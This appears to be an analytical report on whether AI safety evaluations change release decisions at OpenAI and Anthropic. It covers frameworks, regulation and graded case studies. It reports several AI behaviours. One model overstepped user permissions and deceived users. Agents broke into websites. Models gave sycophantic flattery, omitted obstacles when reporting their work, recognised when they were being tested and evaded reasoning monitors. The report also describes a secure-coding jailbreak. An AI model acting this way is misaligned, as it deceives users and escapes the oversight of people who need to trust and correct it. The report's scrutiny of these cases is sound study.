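Anthropic has made a similar change. It used to specify lists of controls for future levels of ability, but found them too rigid. It now recommends that any developer whose model crosses a threshold make a "strong argument" that the model won't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't unconditionally commit to meeting this standard itself, and it concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. It would like third parties to judge these arguments, ideally under national regulation.

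Safety cases suit a field in which tests go out of date every few months, but they make developers' decisions harder to predict than if-then rules do. The company judges a safety case after the results are in, when its executives may already be keen to launch.

### Where a result can lose its influence

Vague thresholds are probably the most common problem. All twelve companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Without a measurable threshold, an evaluator can report that a model completed 40% of a set of attacks, but not whether that exceeds the company's limit.

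Adding a number to a threshold doesn't always make it easier to test. One version of Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research requires AI to have plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress, so that two years of progress happen in one. If the most important inputs to AI normally grow ninefold in a year, they would have to grow 81-fold in that time. No test of a single model can show that AI progress has sped up this much. Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February and admits that it is hard to put into practice. It had earlier concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a previous version of the threshold, but said that the assessment was "more subjective than we would like".

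Anthropic abandoned fixed tests with fixed pass marks in October 2024. It argued that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Those objections are reasonable, but the change has made it much harder to say which result would have led to a different decision.

Results can also arrive too late. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists evaluation timelines, such as testing before deployment, as a common feature of frameworks. But "before deployment" could mean the day before launch. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets no minimum gap between the last test and the launch, so a result could arrive after the company has announced a date and made promises to customers. At Anthropic, outside reviewers receive a risk report up to a week after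 the board does and then have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive 37 days after the board has seen the report. The executives have normally made their decision by then. Anthropic says it is working towards having the outside review finished before the board sees the report.

A developer may also keep training a model after its main safety tests and release a different version from the one it tested. OpenAI says it will update its report to EU regulators if further training materially changes what a model can do, and that it may run lighter tests on new versions. But it considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. That exception could apply often, since OpenAI was preparing GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra.

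Both companies also leave themselves room to respond to competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements after rigorous checks, according to AiNews. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. It therefore promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, or when all its main competitors can show that they have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match.

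This makes some sense, because a pause by one company may not make the world much safer. But it means the same test result can lead to a delay one month and a release the next, even though the model hasn't changed. Stelling and colleagues also warn that standards could fall across the industry if every company measures its risk against the others. Anthropic requires its board and trust to approve marginal risk arguments, which offers some protection against this.

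Test results can most easily fail to reach decisions about internal deployment, because these decisions come early and attract little outside attention. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points out that two incidents OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 involved model versions the public could not use. A model that helps build its successors could also sabotage the experiments meant to test them, for example by quietly changing a few numbers.

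Under its policy, Anthropic reports on many of these decisions afterwards. When staff begin using a model between two risk reports, the company explains in the next report how it decided to allow this and whether the decision still looks reasonable. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and staff could be using the model throughout that time. OpenAI's November rules are stricter as written, because they require a safety review before staff use begins.

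### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

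SB 53 therefore lets developers decide how a test result should affect a release, but they can be penalized for breaking the rules they set. A company that promises to halt above a certain score could be fined for continuing, but it faces little risk of a fine if it promises only to "consider" halting. Developers can also keep their more ambitious commitments separate from their legal ones. OpenAI has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53, and Anthropic also covers the law's requirements in separate documents. Breaking a stricter promise in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* or Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* would probably not lead to a fine under this part of the law.

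The EU asks for more detail about individual models. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. The Code requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. They also prepare a model report, which records a particular model's risk assessment and safeguards.

Of these documents, OpenAI's account of how it follows the code links assessment to release most clearly. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company won't deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company records why, and under what conditions it might stop being acceptable. None of the 20 evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined included such conditions. OpenAI also checks at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. The company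 still decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, but regulators will at least have a written reason to compare with the test results.

In the United States, federal testing of AI models before release is voluntary. *OpenAI Agrees To Let The Government Test Its AI Before Release* reports that an executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. *The Default State* adds that the order explicitly rules out compulsory licences or permits for new models. On paper, a developer could receive an alarming result from government testers and release the model anyway.

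In practice the government had more power than that. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a contributor to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued later that month that the order had in effect created a licensing system. By then the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model, and OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies at the government's request. The essay complained mainly that nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a developer had to show to get approval. It predicted that officials would refuse every request for a general release until they had a standard. If so, even flawless test results could not have changed the government's initial answer.

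## When have evaluation results changed a release?

A safety framework describes how a developer intends to respond to a bad test result. To check whether developers follow these plans, we need releases where outsiders know something about both the result and the decision. OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government have provided several such cases since 2025.

The criterion is still whether a different result would have led to a different decision, all else being equal. Nobody can rerun a launch, so the answer is always an inference. The evidence is strong if the developer changed its plan or treated two similar models differently after a definite result, and no explanation works without that result. It is moderate if the decision-maker cites a result but might well have made the same decision without it. It is weak if nobody has named a result, or if something else explains the decision better.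 A strong grade means that the result probably made a difference, not that the decision was wise.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI was preparing GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. It planned to launch the update in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

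OpenAI's staff tested whether the model stayed within the task and permissions a user had given it, and whether it truthfully told the user what it had done. It did badly on both, and Engadget reports that it was more deceptive than its predecessors. It also used outside tools and services without asking, sometimes when that was risky, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. However, it wrote better and was less likely to give up when a task got hard.

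Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model from being lazy and keeping it within bounds. This is plausible because training that rewards a model for getting past obstacles can also teach it to get past those people put there on purpose.

On September 28 OpenAI announced that it would not release the model. Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar", in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Some reporters called this a cancellation, while Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, called it a delay. Both descriptions are fair, because OpenAI scrapped that version but kept its base model, and planned to find the cause of the problem and train later versions with rewards for the right behaviour.

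OpenAI had other reasons to show restraint that week. It had just halted training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. OpenAI also lost fairly little by holding the update back, because GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old and customers could keep using it.

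But these pressures don't explain the decision without the test results. They may have led OpenAI to raise its standard for release, but they gave it little reason to hold back a model that met that standard, and OpenAI kept releasing models. In October it published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, a sibling of the scrapped model, and includes tests of whether Terra deceives users and respects warnings. The evidence that test results led OpenAI to scrap the earlier model is therefore strong. Its main weakness is that nearly all of it comes from OpenAI, whose statement gave no scores and did not specify the standard.

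The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra gave users only limited protection, because the model they already had, GPT-6 Astra, had a similar fault. On the day of the announcement, AISI published a study in which GPT-6 Astra strayed from safety rules more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, according to an AFP report carried in Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*. Developers seem to need much worse results to withdraw a model than to hold one back.

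### What OpenAI released instead

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after giving up on GPT-6.1 Astra. Anyone expecting an upgrade in October waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer. By then OpenAI had good reasons to hurry. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that it was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation and that Anthropic's stock market debut was days away.

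According to OpenAI's summary of the alignment tests, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". For example, a model might write a report from last year's figures without mentioning that it had failed to connect to the customer's database. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on "Blocker Deception", which appears to be the name for this behaviour.

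This is close to one of the two faults that led OpenAI to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model's lapses may have been milder or rarer, or OpenAI may have accepted in November a fault it had considered unacceptable in September. The summary doesn't show which, because it compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra and not with the scrapped version.

Mowshowitz is more worried about the tests themselves. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Its behaviour may therefore have become worse even though its scores did not change.

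One of the GPT-6.2 results showed that the new models had become easier to trick into answering forbidden requests, so OpenAI adjusted what they refuse. Mowshowitz thinks this fixed part of the problem.

The hacking tests were much less likely to affect the release. The older GPT-6 Astra had already reached "Critical", OpenAI's highest threshold, so even a large improvement would not have put GPT-6.2 Astra in a stricter category. AISI placed GPT-6.2 Astra among the best models at hacking, while the security company Irregular found it no better than GPT-6 Astra.

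### Two Claude models on one day

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 together in May 2025. Before the release, it tested whether either model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. In one experiment, small groups of people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring one. According to the models' system card, people with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Sonnet 4 scored 42% and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%.

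Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model had crossed its capability threshold, but it could no longer do so for Opus 4. A plan on paper is still far from a weapon, and Anthropic did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Under its policy at the time, the uncertainty was reason enough for stricter protections, called ASL-3. These included tighter security for the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and filters that detect and block help with such weapons. Anthropic released Opus 4 with these protections and Sonnet 4 without them.

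Anthropic had its filters ready the day it released Sonnet 4, but left them off that model, which had the more reassuring evaluation results. This is good evidence that Anthropic did not switch on the filters simply because it had them.

The filters also cost enough to give Anthropic a reason to be selective. In an essay quoted in Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that they account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. Observer also gives Anthropic's gross margin as 40%. If that is right, running the models took at most 60 cents of each dollar of revenue, and the filters took up to 3 cents.

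The best explanation is that Anthropic followed its policy, and that the policy depended on the test results. Anthropic may have always meant to protect only its largest model, in which case the tests only confirmed the plan. The evidence here is strong, and the case contrasts with GPT-6.1 Astra because the results changed the safeguards rather than whether the model was released.

### Anthropic's delays in late 2026

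On November 30, 2026, Amodei published an essay that disclosed three delays. The six-week delay applies only to training, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) mistakenly presents all three as a single six-week delay to a model's release.

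In the delay most closely linked to testing, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which are filters that detect harmful use. It had tested the classifiers, and Johnson quotes Amodei as saying "we found they were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause pushed back some launches.

Amodei appears to be describing a case where a result changed a release, but he left out most of the details an outsider would need to check this, including the models, the tests and the original launch dates. The pause evidently did not apply to everything, since Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to its most advanced ones, Fable and Mythos.

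The disclosure was well timed for Anthropic. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares, which had begun trading on November 19, rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. With the company worth about $1.3 trillion, that is a gain of roughly $90 billion. Anthropic also had critics to answer. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

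These motives better explain why Anthropic would publicise a delay than why it would delay a release. The release was already paused when Amodei wrote about it, and nobody could have counted on investors to welcome the pause. But a company might postpone a launch because it lacks computing power or the product isn't ready, and give only the filters as the reason, so the evidence is moderate.

The evidence that evaluation results caused the second delay is weak. Anthropic limited its own staff's internal use of a frontier model "while we continued testing and strengthened our monitoring and controls", but Amodei does not mention a result that prompted this. The company may have been waiting for results, which is sensible, but then we would need to know what it would have done if they had been bad.

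In the third delay, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January so it could move staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect model weights from theft. The delay was not a response to a test result. Amodei called the decision proactive and said that no safety or security incident had prompted it.

### Two launches that hacking tests reshaped

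A developer can also respond to an alarming result by limiting who gets the model. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. *The Deferral Trap*, a publication from the University of Maryland, explains that Anthropic considered the model's hacking abilities too advanced for a broad release. Anthropic instead gave the model to selected technology partners through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before other developers produced models with the same abilities.

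The form of this launch closely fits the result, since giving defenders a head start makes sense only if the model is unusually good at finding flaws. But Anthropic might have started with a small group of partners even if the hacking results had been ordinary, because the most capable models tend to be expensive to run and a model "too dangerous to release" attracts a lot of attention from customers. The evidence that the hacking results kept the model from the public is therefore moderate.

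OpenAI faced a similar decision that summer. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI could not rule out in August that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical hacking ability, and by launch it had decided that the model had reached that level. Before the launch, OpenAI said it would limit access to the most advanced hacking abilities, starting with a group of testers and then expanding defensive use. It released the model on September 3 with stronger protections.

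OpenAI's rules required strong safeguards at this level, so the classification probably mattered. But after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company would surely have tightened its protections even if the new model had scored a little lower. OpenAI's retrospective tests make it harder to separate the effects of the classification and the break-in. They suggested that the safeguards already used on its public models would have prevented the break-in, yet OpenAI strengthened them further for Astra. This case is also moderate evidence that an evaluation result changed a release.

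### Good scores and a bad feeling

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Within days, users posted examples of the model flattering them and endorsing terrible ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout, and soon published an account of what happened, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update had looked good in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with those of everyone else. Some expert testers who talked with the model thought its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests that could delay a launch measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

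OpenAI launched the model because its numbers were good, despite a few people's unease, and later described this decision as "the wrong call". An A/B test was a particularly poor guide here because people often like flattery, at least for a while, so the flattery that makes a sycophantic model a problem can also improve its test results.

OpenAI relied on some of its evaluations in this launch, though it overrode some of its evaluators and people often cite the launch as a case of a company ignoring them. OpenAI says it went ahead because users reacted positively, which implies that negative reactions would have stopped it. The evidence that the good results informed the release is moderate. It rests on one explanation written afterwards, although a company gains little by inventing a story in which it made the mistake. OpenAI later withdrew the release because users complained, not because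 of a scheduled test.

OpenAI promised to start treating problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, based on testers' impressions even when the A/B results looked good. Seventeen months later it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour, despite improvements in other areas that customers would have liked. This decision was in line with the promise, but we can't show that the first episode led to it.

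### Less time to find a problem

Results can change a decision only if testers have time to get them. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days for some staff and outside groups. One person who had tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, said some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Others complained that OpenAI sometimes tested only earlier versions of a model, not the one it released.

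OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks, and that the versions it tested were basically identical to the ones it launched. The efficiency claim is reasonable, since a computer can run thousands of questions overnight that once took people weeks. But automation helps less with the kind of discovery the GPT-4 tester described, where someone notices a problem that no one wrote a test for. The flattery in the GPT-4o update two weeks later was this kind of problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers sensed that something was off but did not explicitly flag flattery before the launch.

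The report suggests that evaluations can lose influence even when no one ignores a result. A manager who shortens a test from two months to one week may never have to overrule the tester, because the test ends before it produces a worrying result. The report does not identify a release that a longer test would have stopped, so it can't count as a case of its own.

### The US government steps in

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Officials allowed them back on July 1, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare.

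The finding at issue was a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Mowshowitz's *AI #173*, written on the seventh day of the withdrawal, reports that the administration would let Fable return once Anthropic had "fixed" the jailbreak. Mowshowitz argued that such a fix was impossible. The jailbreak apparently used requests that resembled ordinary work on secure software to get help with hacking. A model that can write secure code has to understand how attackers break insecure code, so a filter strict enough to stop the jailbreak would also block much of Fable's legitimate programming.

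If Mowshowitz was right, officials restored access without getting what they had asked for. They might have accepted a partial repair, decided the flaw was tolerable, or had other reasons for ending the standoff. In any of these cases, the jailbreak would have influenced the decision to take the models down more than the decision to restore them.

Even the jailbreak's role in the withdrawal of these two models is uncertain. Most models have jailbreaks, so the existence of one can't fully explain why these two were withdrawn. Officials may have thought this jailbreak was unusually serious, or they may have wanted control over the most capable models and used the jailbreak as an opportunity to take it. There is only weak evidence that a different result would have kept the models available. That evidence would become moderate if the government published a technical assessment showing that this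 flaw was worse than those in other companies' models.

OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies, at the government's request. OpenAI's own tests showed no obvious reason for this limited release. GPT-5.6 was meaningfully better at hacking than earlier models, but it did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold because it could find flaws and pieces of attacks but could not carry out a whole attack on a well-defended target by itself. OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release. In the tests, GPT-5.6 was also more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user intended, but no public evidence connects that finding to the government's request.

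Three months after the limited release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI broadly released GPT-6 Astra, which did reach Critical. If hacking scores had determined how widely the government wanted OpenAI to release its models, we would expect the more dangerous model to have had the narrower release. Better safeguards and a change in what officials wanted may each explain some of the difference. Either way, the evidence that test results caused the limited release of GPT-5.6 is weak.

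### What companies tell us about

The cases look like this when sorted by grade.

| Case | What happened to the release | Evidence that a result made the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic added safeguards | Strong |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI called it off | Strong |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI went ahead, then withdrew it | Moderate, for going ahead |
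| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic limited it to partners | Moderate |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI added safeguards and limited some access | Moderate |
| Anthropic's release pause, late 2026 | Anthropic postponed some launches | Moderate |
| Anthropic's internal deployment, late 2026 | Anthropic limited staff use | Weak |
| Two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Government forced a withdrawal | Weak |
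| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | OpenAI limited it at the government's request | Weak |

These cases don't show how AI companies usually behave. We know about most of them because a company chose to disclose them, and companies like to talk about their restraint. Anthropic has a strategic reason to do so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that the company tries to start a "Race to the Top" by showing that responsible practices are possible. When recruits join because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it.

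That may well be good for safety, but it works only if people hear about the practices. Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to publicise a launch it postponed over a test result, but no comparable reason to mention one that went ahead despite a result its staff disliked. Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely, thinks it sometimes does the right thing when that puts it at a disadvantage, and sometimes doesn't. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz adds that all the major developers test their models before release, but this doesn't mean the tests "have any teeth".

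The public tends to learn that a company ignored an evaluation result only when the harm is obvious. Millions of people could see that GPT-4o had started flattering users. If a company overrides a warning that its model gives slightly too much help to someone planning a poisoning, customers won't notice, and the employee who raised the warning may have signed a confidentiality agreement. Companies also have a legal reason to stay silent, because plaintiffs could use a written admission that executives saw a bad result and launched anyway.

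The public record also has a bias in the other direction, because it misses most changes made early in development. Developers produce many versions of a model during training, and they can drop or repair one long before it has a name or a launch date. If a test result leads a researcher to retrain a model months before launch, there is no change to the release left to announce. The change to what GPT-6.2 refuses is a minor example that happened to be reported in a system card. Repairs like it are probably the most common way for a result to affect a model.

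Publicly known cases can badly mislead outsiders about how often companies act on bad evaluation results. Suppose companies get bad results before 20 launches, act on 8 of them and ignore the other 12. They announce 6 of the 8, and leaks expose 2 of the 12. Outsiders then know of 8 cases, and the company acted in 6 of them (75%), although the true share is 40%. Now suppose companies also quietly repaired or dropped 30 other models at an earlier stage because of test results. The true share becomes 38 out of 50 (76%), so the outsiders' estimate is almost right, but only by luck. Outsiders see the same 8 cases in both situations, so they can't tell which one they are in.

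So we can't use these cases to estimate how often results change releases. We would need a list of planned releases, including abandoned ones, with the results that executives saw before they decided. We also can't use the cases to rank companies. Google, Meta and xAI may be absent because they never changed a release in response to a test, or because they did and didn't disclose it.

Two strong examples show that evaluation results sometimes change a release, so evaluations before release are not always just for show. The cases also suggest that when results matter, they usually affect the safeguards, the timing or the list of customers. Even when OpenAI scrapped a model, it reused the base and had a successor on sale within two months. But this pattern may partly reflect which cases become public, because a company that gave up on a whole line of research after an alarming test might not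 want competitors to know why.

Anthropic's next decision should be easier to learn from. Amodei has said that the company may extend its training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. "Satisfied" is vague, but outsiders know about this decision before they know the outcome, so it will count as a case whether Anthropic waits or goes ahead.

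## Do published reports justify the decisions they accompany?

For most releases, outsiders have no evidence such as a changed launch date or a leaked message, only the report that the developer published with the model. They can still judge whether that report would persuade a careful reader who had no other reason to trust the developer. Many reports from 2025 would not persuade such a reader. Anthropic's newer reports come closer, but twice in 2026 METR accepted one of Anthropic's conclusions while finding the published argument for it inadequate.

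### What a report has to show

Suppose a developer releases a model without biological safeguards because it thinks the model can't meaningfully help a novice make a weapon. To justify the release, its report needs to give the reader five things.

1. **The threshold.** The reader needs to know what level of ability would call for safeguards, and roughly what score would suggest that a model has reached it.
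2. **The result.** A score needs a margin of error and something to compare it with, such as how well experts do on the same questions.
3. **The reason the result is on the safe side.** If the model outscores virologists, the developer has to explain why a novice using it would still fail. For example, the test might cover only written troubleshooting, while most novices fail at the physical work.
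4. **The effort behind the result.** This includes the tools, prompts and number of attempts that the testers gave the model, and whether they switched off its refusals.
5. **The remaining uncertainty.** The most useful part is a description of the results that would have led the developer to the opposite conclusion.

The third item is the easiest to leave out, because a table of scores followed by a verdict looks complete without it.

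### High scores beside reassuring verdicts

In its June 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind gave the model's scores on six multiple-choice tests of biology and chemistry. It concluded that the model did not "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" of making a weapon. It compared the scores with those of earlier Gemini models, but not with those of people.

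In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) added human experts' scores to the same chart. Gemini beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

Gemini could perform like an expert on these six tests without being dangerous. The experts took a harder version of one test, so that comparison makes Gemini look better than it should, and no multiple-choice test measures whether someone can grow a virus. Google DeepMind may have had good reasons like these, but it didn't explain why a model that performs like an expert on these tests would leave the bottlenecks in place, or what score would have changed its conclusion.

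OpenAI's reports had a similar gap for hacking. In spring 2025 the company reasoned that its models were not dangerous, partly because they could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. It never said what would be sufficient. One of its systems, deep research, had solved 70% of these challenges without internet access. That may well be insufficient, since real targets are often harder than puzzles.

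OpenAI was more candid about how close its models were to the biology threshold, describing them as "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. Its o3 model had matched or beaten experts on three of four tests, and OpenAI thought the fourth was becoming too easy to be informative. Here too, the system card didn't explain what still kept o3 below the threshold.

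These decisions have a decent defence. The tests consist of short, self-contained tasks, whereas a real attack takes weeks of work in which the attacker has to remember what went wrong last time. If models are much worse at long projects than at test questions, a company can reasonably set the pass mark very high. But a company that believes this is admitting that we can learn little from its high scores, so it should describe what else its conclusion rests on.

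Low scores can be uninformative too, if the testers didn't try very hard. Google DeepMind originally reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, where it gave the model one attempt at each task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic got 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7 on a set of AI research tasks. METR had already got 0.51 on the same set from the previous model. Anthropic said its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, but didn't explain why. Someone who saw only the lower score in each pair would think the models were much further from being dangerous.

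### Checking three reports against a standard

These examples could be unrepresentative, so a systematic check is useful. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, non-profits and AI companies. Its 28 criteria, in six groups, cover how tests are reported, not the quality of the tests.

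Reed and two colleagues, who had all helped write the standard, applied it to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Usually two of them scored each test independently, then all three met to settle disagreements. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising the scores. The companies had published all three reports before the standard came out, so they could not have followed it.

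| Group of criteria | What it asks for | What the three reports contained |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The danger in question, results that would rule it in or out, a sample question | No sample questions |
| Test design and grading | Number and type of questions, how the answers are marked | OpenAI clearly explained its changes to one test, but not the effect of using an easier version of another |
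| Elicitation | Model version, active safeguards, prompts and tools | No full account of elicitation |
| Model's performance | Typical scores, margin of error, results under other conditions | Labelled confidence intervals for the virology test from Google DeepMind only |
| Comparison | Experts' scores, or a reason for leaving them out | Experts' virology scores from OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Google DeepMind |
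| Interpretation | Conclusions, what would have overturned them, time allowed for interpreting results, disagreements | No concrete conditions for overturning a conclusion |

At most 23 criteria can apply to any one test because some are alternatives, such as those for tests graded by people and those for tests graded by a model. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23, and none met the other seven. Scores for individual tests were much lower. OpenAI met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one of its laboratory tests but only 8 of 22 for a set of longer questions. Anthropic's best score was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

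All three reports would have been much better, with little extra work, if each company had copied what the other two did best. The facts the reports left out were often already in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

An omission in OpenAI's system card for o3 could have seriously misled readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests that o3 was no better at virology. But OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks a single correct answer. When SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, in which they have to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version apparently didn't detect this difference. OpenAI stated which version it used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation, but OpenAI didn't warn readers that the choice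 might hide an improvement.

The most important omission here is the conditions that would overturn a conclusion, because they would tell outsiders which results could have changed the decision. Anthropic came closest to providing them by publishing thresholds for individual tests, but it didn't explain how it would combine the results. Without that explanation, readers can't tell why Claude Sonnet 4's score was low enough for Anthropic to release it without the biological filters it put on Opus 4, even though the results very probably influenced that decision.

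Reed and colleagues suggest that companies publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a much higher risk. Companies would not have to commit to fixed scores and could revise the set as they learned more.

Three reports are a small sample, and they came from companies that reported more than most. Some competitors had published no report on their best model, or one with too little detail to score. The comparison also depends on judgement and covers one kind of test in one field. Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed.

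### From scores to arguments

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that Anthropic's models posed a very low but "not fully negligible" risk of taking misaligned actions that contribute to a catastrophe. A risk report like this has to include the connecting argument that the system cards left out. Anthropic published it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was low.

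When a company spells out its argument, a reviewer can find the weak step. METR (2026) did this in May with part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It based this argument partly on a survey about how people used Opus 4.6.

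METR thought the survey showed very little because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. METR's own research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". A bigger problem was that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research long before it could do all of it.

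METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 was released. METR had tested the model itself, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a whole field.

Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but this later evidence can't have informed its decision to release the model in February. The company may have had better private evidence at the time. However, METR saw some non-public material, and the reasons it gave for agreeing with Anthropic came from the later evidence. Being right about the risk doesn't show that the decision was justified by what Anthropic knew in February.

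### Ruling out misalignment

A developer can show that its model is too weak to do harm by pointing to tasks the model failed. It is much harder to show that a capable model has no tendency to do harm. Anthropic attempted both in its August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers two internal models as well as public ones. The report divides the argument about misalignment into eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. The third is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic doesn't know about.

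*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's October assessment of Anthropic's argument that the risk was low. The reviewers' best guess was that this conclusion was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that METR's own methods would have detected a higher risk.

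In effect, the justification depends mostly on the first claim. That is fine for now, but an argument based on a model's limited ability gets weaker as models become more capable, so Anthropic will increasingly need the third claim to be true.

Anthropic supports the third claim with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, the way it trained the new models, and an alignment assessment, which is a collection of tests and observations of how a model behaves. It thinks two of these make hidden misalignment "unlikely" and the other two make it "somewhat unlikely", and it concludes that the four together make it "very unlikely".

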